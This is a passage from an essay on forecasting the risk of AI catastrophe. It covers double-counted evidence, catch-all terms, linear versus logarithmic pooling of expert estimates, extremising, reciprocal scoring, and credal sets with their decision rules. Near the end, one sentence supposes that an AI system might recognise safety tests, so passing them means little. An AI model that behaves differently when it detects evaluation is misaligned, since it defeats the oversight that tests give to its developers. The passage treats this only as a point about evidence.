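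If the second piece of evidence follows from the first, this factor is 1 and doesn't change the estimate. Using the factor the second piece would have on its own would count the same evidence twice.

Robins's corrections probably overlapped. Superforecasters know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong, and they can see whether AI companies are panicking. If their low figures already reflect both, only the factor of 0.2 should apply. The odds are then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, a probability of 10.7%, which is about twice the 5.1% from applying all three corrections. The right figure is likely to be between these two, because developers also know things that superforecasters don't.

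A correction can also rely on evidence already used in the model. When Robins estimated the chance that people would stop a dangerous AI in time, he was hopeful partly because the people at the companies did not want to die. He then gave much the same reason for the factor of 0.6. Our expert can avoid counting evidence twice by listing the evidence behind every number, inside and outside the model, and crossing out any repeats.

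She should also choose her corrections before she sees the result. Shapira objected that one could easily think of further factors, some of which would push the estimate back up. Robins had expected a figure of 1% to 5% before he began, and the corrections brought the estimate to 3.38%. He said that they spelled out the reasons behind his intuition. That may be true, but then the estimate was mostly his intuition, and the model had added little to it.

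### A weight in place of factors

By August 2026 Robins had concluded that the stacked factors were "completely wrong". His modelled risk was now 42.22%. He dropped two of the corrections and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, which came from the panel survey of May and June 2026:

0.88% + 0.4 × (42.22% − 0.88%) = 17.42%.

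The average has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula. In effect, Robins gives his own model a 40% chance of being the one to rely on, and uses an estimate of 0.88% if it isn't.

Going from the old estimate to the new one in stages shows where the increase came from.

| Change, in this order | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 2025 method: 37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 3.4% |
| Drop the corrections for failed prophecies and calm insiders | 7.5% |
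| Replace the factor of 0.2 with an 80% weight on 0.88% | 8.2% |
| Lower that weight to 60% | 15.5% |
| Raise the modelled risk from 37.5% to 42.22% | 17.4% |

A year of news about AI, as far as it affected the steps of the model, accounts for only about 2 of the 14 percentage points. The change of weight accounts for about 7. (Some of that was a response to news too, as superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to an AI success in mathematics that came in July 2025.)

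Robins calls the 60% "largely arbitrary". With a weight of 80% on the superforecasters, the estimate would be 9.1%, and with 40% it would be 25.7%. That is a wide range, and he might reasonably want to express it by giving equal probability to the two weights. But the average of 9.1% and 25.7% is 17.4%, exactly where he started. Any distribution of weights centred on 60% gives the same answer, however wide it is and however many levels he adds, as long as his doubt about the weight is unrelated to his doubt about the two figures. He would do better to look for a reason to centre it somewhere else. (The form of the average matters as well. A logarithmic pool with the same weights would give about 5%.)

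### Whether the two figures describe the same event

The superforecasters' 0.88% is for AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins's 42.22% is less clearly defined. He says people should specify what they mean by "doom" but doesn't do so himself, though in 2025 he wrote of everyone being dead. His model gives a date for human-level AI, which he expects by 2040, but not for the catastrophe. In 2025 he gave 2040 as the deadline for doom, and in 2026 he compared his figure with a forecast for 2050.

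The survey also had separate questions about slow and rapid AI progress, but Robins quotes the 0.88% without tying it to either. In his model, human-level AI by 2040 is nearly certain, so the forecast for rapid progress would be the better match.

None of this matters much for the superforecasters' side of the average. Using their median for 2100, 2.4%, would raise the result to 18.3%. If they thought extinction impossible, the result would fall to 16.9%. Robins's figure matters a lot more and is worth checking first, because it supplies almost all of the 17.42%. If he used his model to ask only about a tenth of humanity dying by 2050, and got 25%, the average would be 10.5%. He could also get more than 42.22%, since a disaster can kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone.

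### Possibilities that nobody has listed

So far the second term of the formula has stood for known kinds of failure, such as a bug or a bad assumption. It also has to cover things nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of doom. Option uncertainty is roughly doubt about what our choices would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether we have listed all the relevant ways the world could be. Adding detail to the steps we have already listed won't remove state-space uncertainty.

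In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide harmful events into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. Every new story moves an event from the third category to the second. Their final risk estimate covers only the first two categories, because nobody can estimate the risk of an event nobody has described.

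Our expert can't leave out the third category, since she wants the probability of a catastrophe from any AI cause. She can add a catch-all term. Say her listed routes give 5%, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the list misses something important, and she would put the risk at 10% in that case. Her credence is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.

She has no model behind the 10%. The right figure could even be lower than 5%, because the possibilities she didn't list include ways of being saved. The way she built her model gives her some idea of the direction of its error, though, because a list of routes to disaster will tend to leave some out, and a list of things that must all go wrong will tend to leave out safeguards.

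The catch-all is also hard to update. Suppose she gives 95% to the accounts of AI development that she knows and 5% to "something else". Then an event occurs that had only a 1% chance under the known accounts. If it had a 20% chance under "something else", the weight on "something else" rises from 5% to 51%. But nobody can derive the 20%, because no predictions follow from "something else". She can say only that surprises should raise its weight and that she should start looking for a new account.

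When she thinks of a new route to catastrophe, some of its probability should come out of the catch-all. In the 6% above, the catch-all supplies 2 points. If the new route is worth half a point and is the sort of thing she meant the catch-all to cover, the catch-all falls to 1.5 points and the total stays at 6%. Without this adjustment, her estimate would rise every time somebody described a new scenario to her. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may make the opposite mistake and conclude that few remain to be imagined.

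A catch-all can therefore account for the probability of unlisted events, but it doesn't help her decide which safeguard to build. She doesn't need a second catch-all for whatever the first has missed, because her list is either adequate or it isn't.

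## Combining the estimates of several people

Our expert can also ask other people for their estimates and combine them. Suppose she trusts two people equally, and one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 25%. (These were the sceptics' and the concerned group's medians at the start of their 2023 project.) Two common ways to combine the figures are the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which gives 12.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.8%. To choose between these methods, she has to think about why the two people disagree.

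### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of people's probabilities. With equal weights, it gives

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 25% = 12.55%.

For a yes-or-no event, a logarithmic pool is instead a weighted geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average behind Froolow's 1.6%. Here the odds are 1/999 and 1/3, so with equal weights the pooled odds are

√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.0183,

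which is a probability of about 1.8%.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the linear pool as the most frequently used rule in fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis. It often outperforms more sophisticated rules, which tend to fit the quirks of past data. The choice between the two pools usually matters little, since they typically differ by less than three percentage points when everyone's answer is between 10% and 90%, but many estimates of AI catastrophe are far below 10%.

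### Merging outcomes and learning from evidence

The linear pool keeps probabilities consistent when we merge or split outcomes. Suppose exactly one of three companies will be the first to build human-level AI. Each of three people gives 50% to a different company and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives every company one third. The logarithmic pool, applied to each company separately, gives 32.5%, and the three figures add up to only 97.4%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which uses an example with the same numbers, treats this as a decisive objection. We could scale the figures to add up to 100%, but then each company's chance would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

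The logarithmic pool handles shared evidence better than the linear pool, because it gives the same result whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose both of our expert's advisers see evidence that each considers three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds triple, so 0.1% becomes 0.3% and 25% becomes 50%. The logarithmic pool of the new figures is 5.2%, the same as tripling the odds of the old pooled estimate of 1.8%. The linear pool of the new figures is 25%, but tripling the odds of the old pooled estimate of 12.55% gives 30%.

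A defender of the linear pool can reply that she should also have changed the weights. The adviser who said 25% had thought the evidence about 1.5 times as likely to turn up as the other adviser had, so its arrival is a reason to give that adviser more weight. Raising the weight from 50% to 60% brings the linear pool of the new figures to 30% and removes the inconsistency. A logarithmic pool with fixed weights does not use this information about who predicted better.

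Whichever rule she uses, she should convert everyone's answers to the event and deadline she cares about before pooling them. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 2% a year and the other at 0.02% a year. Over 75 years, these come to 78% and 1.5%, with a mean of 40%. If she averages the yearly figures first, she gets 1.01% a year, which comes to 53% over 75 years. If one of the advisers is right and she doesn't know which, 40% is correct. Each year without a catastrophe would make the lower rate more believable, and a constant 1.01% doesn't account for that.

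### Why the two people disagree

The linear pool fits when the estimates are rival hypotheses. If our expert thinks one adviser has the right model and the other has nothing to add, but can't tell which is which, then the expert's estimate is the average of the two, 12.55%.

But if each adviser knows something the other doesn't, a pooled estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each learns a separate fact that favours "no" by three to one. Both now say 25%, but somebody who knew both facts would say 10%. If they had instead started at 10% and learned separate facts that favoured "yes" by three to one, they would also say 25%, but somebody who knew both facts would say 50%. Either pool would give 25% in both cases.

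Averaging people's estimates can give a badly wrong answer, as a simple card game shows. Ann, Bob and Carol each receive one of three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Bob look at their own cards, and each says that Carol has a 50% chance of holding the king. If either of them had the king, that person would have said 0%. Carol must therefore have it, but any average of the two estimates is still 50%.

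In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin and separately toss it 100 times each. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for each possible bias, they end up with the beliefs of one person who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion of heads is right, but half the evidence is lost, because together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses. A linear pool of the same probabilities does worse, with one peak near 30% and another near 70%.

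For the next toss alone, however, the linear pool works well. If the two people had seen 10 and 20 heads in 100 tosses each, their joint record would be 30 in 200, or 15%. The linear pool of 10% and 20% is also 15%, while the logarithmic pool is 14.3%. So having different evidence is not by itself a reason to use the logarithmic pool. If each of our expert's advisers has counted how often a different set of new technologies caused disasters, their evidence resembles the coin tosses, and she should average their probabilities. If they know different facts about how AI systems behave, their evidence is more like the separate facts that favour "yes" or "no".

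The best case for the logarithmic pool comes from a simulation that a commenter posted beneath *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In it, well-calibrated forecasters follow the same stream of news about a question but stop at different, random times. Those who follow it longest know the most and tend to give the probabilities furthest from 50%. The logarithmic pool gives such probabilities more influence, and in the simulation it beat the linear pool across a wide range of settings.

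But an extreme figure is a sign of knowledge only if the person started near the middle. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence favoring no catastrophe by 999 to 1 to reach 0.1%, but only by 3 to 1 to reach 25%. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs no evidence to stay there, and needs evidence favoring catastrophe by 333 to 1 to reach 25%. People disagree about where to start with AI catastrophe, so our expert can't assume that the adviser who says 0.1% knows more.

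### How much one answer can matter

If the sceptical adviser lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the linear pool falls from 12.55% to 12.5%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 1.8% to 0.002%.

Critics of the logarithmic pool find this unacceptable for decisions. If one of two equally trusted experts puts the risk at 25%, a small precaution is still worth taking, however confident the other is that the risk is negligible. Supporters reply that a well-calibrated person wouldn't say one in a billion without decisive evidence. I think the critics are right about most published figures of this kind, because experts often report their model's output and leave out the chance that the model is wrong. If experts allow for that chance before pooling their estimates, figures like one in a billion should become rare, and much of the dispute goes away.

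In a large group, very high answers can also distort the result. Suppose 88 people all say 0.4%, and then one switches to 90%. The linear pool more than triples, to 1.4%, while the logarithmic pool rises only to 0.44%. If that person switches to one in a trillion instead, the linear pool stays at about 0.4% and the logarithmic pool falls to 0.31%. The median stays at 0.4% in both cases, but it would do so even if the lone dissenter were right.

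### Tests on resolved questions

We can compare the rules on questions whose answers are now known. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) did this with forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool was more accurate than the linear pool and the median, and a version that moved the combined probability further from 50% was the most accurate.

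A later comparison on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, covered 847 resolved questions. It used the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better.

| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
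| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Logarithmic pool, pushed away from 50% | 0.131 | 0.115 |

The logarithmic pool did better than the linear pool here too, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool twice as much as replacing it with a logarithmic one.

The logarithmic pool may have done better in these tests mainly because its results are usually further from 50% than the linear pool's, rather than because of how it treats evidence. The groups in both tests had been too cautious, so any rule that made their forecasts more extreme would have helped. When an analyst adjusted how extreme both pools' forecasts were to suit the Metaculus data, their Brier scores were identical. The logarithmic pool still did slightly better on a different score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

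Newer results from the XPT support pooling forecasts but don't settle which pooling rule to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but the medians didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

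All these tests used questions about the near future. They show that combining forecasts usually helps, but they give our expert only weak evidence for choosing 1.8% over 12.6% when two people's estimates differ by a factor of 250 and the event has never happened.

### Pushing the pooled figure away from 50%

Extremising means moving a pooled forecast away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 25% falls from 1.8% to 0.25%. With a power of 2.5, a rule of thumb suggested in one guide to pooling, it falls to 0.0045%.

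Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving an average further from 50% can improve it. One reason is that an estimate close to 0% or 100% has more room to err towards the middle than away from it, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem. The other reason is that people who know they have only part of the evidence sensibly keep their estimates closer to 50%. If ten people have each seen a different clue pointing the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has.

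The right amount of extremising depends on how much information people share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes differences between forecasts to the information people have and how they use it. Forecasters studying an election may read different articles, or use different parts of the same one.

Independent pieces of evidence add up when probabilities are expressed as log odds. If *n* people start from the same log odds and each then learns something independent, someone who had all their evidence would add up their shifts. The logarithmic pool takes the average shift, which is too small by a factor of *n*. If they have all seen the same evidence, the average shift is right. When their evidence partly overlaps, the average shift should therefore be multiplied by a factor between 1 and *n*.

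This correction has to start from the estimate people held before they saw their evidence, which need not be 50%. Suppose two people both began at 1%, and separate evidence raised each of them to 5%. Doubling the shift from 1%, measured in log odds, gives 22%. Ordinary extremising with a power of two instead doubles the distance from 50%, which gives 0.3%. That is below the 1% they started from, even though both people's evidence raised their estimates.

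Extremising is risky for AI catastrophe for other reasons too. People who estimate this risk have often read the same arguments and one another's figures, so much of their evidence overlaps. We also have no past AI catastrophes from which to work out the right power. Even on Metaculus, which has hundreds of resolved questions, the right power may change over time, because forecasts there were clearly too cautious before 2020 and much less so afterwards. On the 847 questions, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but worsened the score that penalises confident mistakes. Our expert would do better not to extremise unless she can say what each person knew that the others didn't.

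### Choosing between the pools is another pool

Suppose she finds the arguments for the two pools equally good and gives each half the weight. She then needs another rule to combine 12.55% and 1.8%. Their linear pool is 7.2%, and their logarithmic pool is 4.9%. Pooling those two results in both ways gives 6.02% and 5.92%, and further rounds bring both figures to 5.97%.

The regress converges to a definite number that depends on the weights, as it did when she averaged rival answers earlier. The number is about 10% if she puts 80% of the weight on the linear pool throughout, and 2.9% if she puts 20% on it.

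She can end the regress over rules by treating the weights as her credences in rival hypotheses about her advisers. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that one adviser is right and the other has nothing to add, in which case she would believe 12.55%. She gives the other 50% to both being partly right in a way that the logarithmic pool captures, in which case she would believe 1.8%. For a bet, she must then use the ordinary mean of the two, 7.2%. If she said 4.9% instead, Kyburg's cunning bettor could take money from her. Further doubt about the 50% matters only if it changes the mean.

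She still has to judge the weight, but she can look for evidence about it. She could ask each adviser what they have read, or let them talk and see whether they change their figures. In the 2023 project, eight weeks of reading and argument did little to close the gap. If the two groups had disagreed mainly because each had facts that the other lacked, their figures should have moved much closer together. This is a reason to put more than half the weight on the linear pool in this case.

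### Predicting what other people will say

So far, each higher level of doubt has been another judgment by the same person. But our expert can get new data from a higher level by asking people to predict one another's answers.

The behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 65% of a crowd say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the crowd's average prediction was that 75% would say so. "No" then gets 35% of the answers against a predicted 25%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia expect most of the crowd to agree with them.

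The "surprisingly popular" method relies on some people knowing the answer and understanding why others miss it. It is hard to see who would have that knowledge about an AI catastrophe. Suppose that 4% of a group say a catastrophe will happen by 2100, and the group had predicted that 2% would say so. The method would then select "yes", even though 96% said no. We would learn only that more people expect a catastrophe than the group thought.

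Reciprocal scoring encourages careful work by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and give larger prizes for closer predictions. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question well should do the same research and report what she finds. The organisers can pay her within weeks, even if the question is about 2100.

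The incentive can also reward lazy answers if everyone expects everyone else to give one. In an example from Karger and colleagues, forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The whole group could settle on 0, on 100 million from a quick search, or on 500 million from serious modelling, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. They argue that the lazy outcomes become unstable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work. A person with private information also has a reason to leave it out, because the other team won't have it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will.

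Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants. They asked ten questions, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, that would be resolved by the end of the month. Some participants could win a prize for being close to the outcome and others for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, while a control group got no reward for accuracy. Those who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those who tried to match the outcome. Their median score was 0.52 standard deviations better than the control group's average, compared with 0.53 for those who tried to match the outcome and 0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave around their best guesses, those who tried to match the superforecasters did slightly worse.

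This is good evidence that people will make an effort to predict the views of a panel they respect. But the questions were short-range, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about the years after 2030, so participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the median forecasts of everyone with those of the 20% of each group who best predicted others' forecasts.

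| Group | Extinction due to AI by 2100: everyone | Extinction due to AI by 2100: best predictors of others | Over 10% of humanity killed by AI by 2100: everyone | Over 10% of humanity killed by AI by 2100: best predictors of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 12% | 3% |

In both groups, people who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk. This is not enough to conclude that the lower estimates are more accurate, because the top fifth of the experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how their colleagues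 think.

Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The XPT participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of long-term risk, but on the questions resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy and those estimates. If our expert weighted people by their reciprocal scores, she would partly be weighting them by how closely they already agreed with the superforecasters.

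## Using a set of probabilities instead of one

Every pooling rule would turn 0.1% and 25% into a single number, but our expert could decline to pool them. Some philosophers and statisticians think that when evidence is scant, a person should keep every probability her evidence doesn't rule out, instead of having a single credence. These probabilities make up her credal set, which for our expert might contain every value from 1% to 20%. She would no longer need weights, but she would have to explain why the set stops at 1% and 20%, and how she will act when different values in it support different choices.

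### What a set leaves open

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better an estimate than 18% or 91%, and a faster brain wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Elga argues against credal sets, but first quotes several of their defenders, including Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce. Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

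Having no definite credence is different from having one and being unsure what it is. A person with a definite credence may still answer the button test differently depending on her mood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), Levi thought the more interesting case was a person who knows her own mind perfectly well and still has no definite credence.

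If our expert uses a second-order distribution that spreads her belief evenly from 1% to 20%, her average probability is 10.5%. She should then pay up to $10.50 for a ticket worth $100 if a disaster happens, and sell one for anything more. With a credal set over the same range, she has no weights to average. Every probability in the set makes the ticket a good buy below $1 and a good sale above $20, but between those prices her beliefs don't determine whether she should buy or sell. This is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent to buying at $10, a ten-cent discount would persuade her, but with the credal set her beliefs still wouldn't determine whether she should buy at $9.90.

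The result of an even spread also depends on how she describes the risk. Suppose she knows only that a certain kind of accident happens on average once every 10 to 100 years, which is a yearly risk of about 1% to 10%. If she spreads her belief evenly over the yearly risk, the average is 5.5%. If she spreads it evenly over the number of years, the average yearly risk is 2.6%. Her evidence gives her no reason to prefer either description. If she uses a set that includes both distributions, and others like them, she doesn't have to choose.

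A set of probabilities can also come from precise judgements. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a company will release an unsafe system and a 50% chance that the public safeguards will fail, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability of both is at least 10%, because the two chances add up to 110%, and at most 50%, because both events together can't be more likely than the safeguards failing. Multiplying the two chances to get 30% would assume that the events are independent.

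Strictly, a credal set contains probability functions, which also specify how claims are related. Her ranges for a disaster by 2050 and by 2100 may overlap, but every function in the set makes a disaster by 2100 at least as likely as one by 2050.

### Where the set begins and ends

Someone who finds 5% arbitrary may well find a range of 1% to 20% arbitrary too, since 0.8% to 22% might seem just as reasonable. She could let the lower end lie anywhere from 0.5% to 2% and the upper end anywhere from 15% to 25%, but then she has four numbers to defend instead of two. If she gives weights to the possible ends and to the values between them, she can average these to get a single probability again.

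A set of probabilities doesn't end the regress by itself. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that we should get off what he calls the "uncertainty escalator" at a single probability. Carr (2019) agrees that a set has the same problem it was meant to solve. Carr thinks someone with imprecise evidence should be uncertain about what to believe, but can still have a precise credence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends, on practical grounds, using a set of probabilities without going on to sets of sets. Someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the Moon, while someone calculating the tides has to include the Moon but can ignore Venus. Likewise, a set is worth using if it captures something that a single number misses, but a set of sets may add too little to justify the extra work. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide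 where the range of probabilities should start and end.

Walley's approach helps more. He thought that most such models describe only part of what a person believes. On that reading, someone who gives a range of "1% to 20%" is prepared to say that the risk is at least 1% and at most 20%, and has made no further judgement. The ends then don't have to be exact. If she is right to say 1% to 20%, she would also be right to say 0.5% to 25%, though she would be saying less.

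The formula for an argument that may be unsound can give her bounds of this kind. Suppose she is at least 80% confident that her argument is sound, and thinks the risk is between 2% and 10% if it is. Her credence in catastrophe could be as low as 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% if a flaw in the argument would mean no risk, and as high as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28% if a flaw would make catastrophe certain. She still has to choose the 80% figure, but it is much easier to defend as a minimum than as an exact value.

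### Ranking sets by confidence

She could also give several sets, one inside another. She might say with low confidence that the risk is between 4% and 6%, with medium confidence that it is between 1% and 20%, and with high confidence that it is between 0.1% and 50%.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed such a scheme in 1982. They rate each probability function for reliability, set aside those that aren't reliable enough, and decide with the rest. Hill (2018) defends an approach based on confidence in beliefs, in which the stakes determine how much confidence a decision needs. She could use the narrow set to decide whether to read another article on AI risk, but would need a wider one to decide whether to support a ban.

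Climate scientists already report some findings with both a probability and a level of confidence. Slides by Hill quote a 2021 assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It found that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, with high confidence, and very likely to be below 5°C, with medium confidence. "Likely" and "very likely" stand for probabilities, while the level of confidence depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well it agrees.

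A ranking can't be reduced to a single probability, because nobody can average "medium" and "high". Someone must still decide how much confidence a decision needs, but that is a choice about how cautious to be, and people who agree on the evidence can reasonably differ over it. The approach is least helpful for the largest risks. The stakes in an AI catastrophe are about as high as possible, so our expert would have to use her widest set, 0.1% to 50%, which rules out very little.

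### Choosing with a set

Suppose a government wants to protect itself against an AI failure that would do $100 billion of damage, and our expert's set of probabilities for this failure runs from 1% to 20%. Basic safeguards cost $2 billion and halve the probability. Full safeguards cost $6 billion and cut it by 80%. If the probability without safeguards is *p*, the expected losses (in billions of dollars) are 100*p* for doing nothing, 2 + 50*p* for basic safeguards and 6 + 20*p* for full ones.

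| Option | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 20% | Half the weight on each | Best choice if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1.0 billion | $20 billion | $10.5 billion | below 4% |
| Basic safeguards | $2.5 billion | $12 billion | $7.25 billion | 4% to 13.3% |
| Full safeguards | $6.2 billion | $10 billion | $8.1 billion | above 13.3% |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the standard account of the worst-case rule in 1989. For each option, she finds the probability in the set that gives the worst expected result, then picks the option for which that result is least bad. Here it is full safeguards, with an expected loss of $10 billion. (She should not look at the worst *outcome* instead. The failure can happen despite the safeguards, so she would be comparing losses of $100 billion, $102 billion and $106 billion, and would do nothing.)

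The worst-case rule fits the way many people bet. In a problem from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue explains both choices, because it would have to be below one third for the first and above one third for the second. If the probability of blue can be anything from zero to two thirds, the worst-case rule leads to both choices. The rule's drawback is that a single extreme value can determine the decision, as the 20% does in the safeguards example.

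A weighted mix of the best and worst cases is less extreme. With half the weight on each, she should choose basic safeguards. She should do nothing if the worst case gets less than about 16% of the weight, and choose full safeguards if it gets more than about 65%. But all three options do worst at 20%, so weighting the two ends equally is the same as using a single probability of 10.5%. Elga objects that rules like this defeat the purpose of having a set. If her evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 10.5%, it is hard to see how it could require her to act as if she had that credence.

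Levi's rule first rejects only the options that are not best at any probability in the set. Each of the three options is best at some probability between 1% and 20%, so all of them remain and the rule doesn't settle the choice. It still wouldn't settle the choice if basic safeguards became $100 million cheaper. Levi allows her to choose among the remaining options on other grounds, such as how much she dislikes a large loss.

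His rule does eliminate some options. It would reject intermediate safeguards that cost $4.2 billion and cut the probability by 65%, because they are never best. Basic safeguards are better whenever the probability is below 14.7%, and full safeguards are better whenever it is above 12%. A more permissive rule, maximality, would keep the intermediate safeguards, because it rejects an option only if one other option is better under every probability in the set.

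The ends of the set matter less in this example than the objection about arbitrariness suggests. Changing the upper end from 20% to 18% or 25% changes no verdict. Lowering it to 12% rules out full safeguards under Levi's rule and makes basic safeguards the choice under the worst-case rule. Our expert should therefore ask whether the probability could be above 13.3%, not whether the set stops at 18% or 20%.

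### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with a set of probabilities is acceptable. His example is about rain, but it also works with our expert's set. Someone offers to sell her a ticket for $9 that pays $100 if a disaster happens, then immediately offers to buy an identical ticket from her for $11. She knows about both offers in advance, and her opinion of the risk doesn't change between them. If she accepts both, she gains $2 whether or not a disaster happens.

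With a single credence, she would accept the first offer if her credence is above 9% and the second if it is below 11%, so she would always accept at least one. With a set from 1% to 20%, the first offer's expected result ranges from a loss of $8 to a gain of $11, and the second's from a loss of $9 to a gain of $10. Levi's rule lets her refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee her $2. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

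Elga considers several ways to keep her from refusing both offers. She could narrow her set of probabilities after each choice so that her later choices are consistent with it, but then putting on a rain poncho would have to make her more confident that it will rain. She could instead follow a plan, or count the two refusals together as an irrational sequence. Elga answers that the second offer has the same consequences whether or not she received the first, so if she cares only about money, refusing it can't be irrational in one case but not in the other.

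Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the worst-case rule escapes the argument. Our expert can foresee that if she buys the ticket, she will also accept the second offer, since a certain $2 is better than a possible expected loss of $8. If she doesn't buy it, she will refuse the second offer too and gain nothing, so she buys it. But Elga points out that the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

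Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the more permissive rules by arguing that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person makes a series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his argument would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. In practice, our expert can protect herself by comparing whole plans before she starts. Accepting both offers is better than refusing both under every probability in her set, and once she has bought the ticket she can no longer refuse both.

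Even if Elga is right, people with the same evidence may disagree. One may have a credence of 3% and another 15%, as long as each has a single number.

### When learning widens the set

Learning something can widen a credal set, an effect called dilation. In a version of an example from the philosopher Roger White, a friend of our expert knows whether a company's secret safety test found a serious fault. The expert's credal set for a fault runs from 10% to 80%. The friend takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "fault" or "no fault", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, hiding which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "fault" facing up.

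Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if there was a fault, so her range for heads is also 10% to 80%. If "no fault" had landed facing up, the range would have been 20% to 90%. White finds this absurd and asks why her credence was precise to begin with, when she knew beforehand that it would turn into a wide range whatever she saw.

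The best answer is that each probability function in the set updates properly. A function that assigns a fault 80% probability gives heads 80% after she sees "fault" and 20% after she sees "no fault", which averages to the original 50%. What she sees is relevant to heads unless a fault is exactly 50% likely, and she has no single view of how likely it is. Several people with different precise views about the fault would likewise agree about heads at first and disagree afterwards, without any of them making a mistake.

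This removes the apparent paradox, but dilation can still cost her money. Suppose she can win $15 if the coin landed heads and lose $10 if it landed tails. Before looking, she expects to gain $2.50. After looking, a worst-case reasoner would refuse the bet whichever word she saw, because it has an expected loss of $7.50 if the chance of heads is 10% and $5 if it is 20%. If she can't commit to the bet beforehand, she should pay up to $2.50 not to look.

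Evidence about AI can have a similar effect. Passing a safety test is reassuring if the system can't recognise tests, but may be worthless or even worrying if it can. Someone with no definite view on whether it can may have a wider range of probabilities after seeing the result than before. So the width of a set is a poor measure of how little a person knows.

### Starting from complete ignorance

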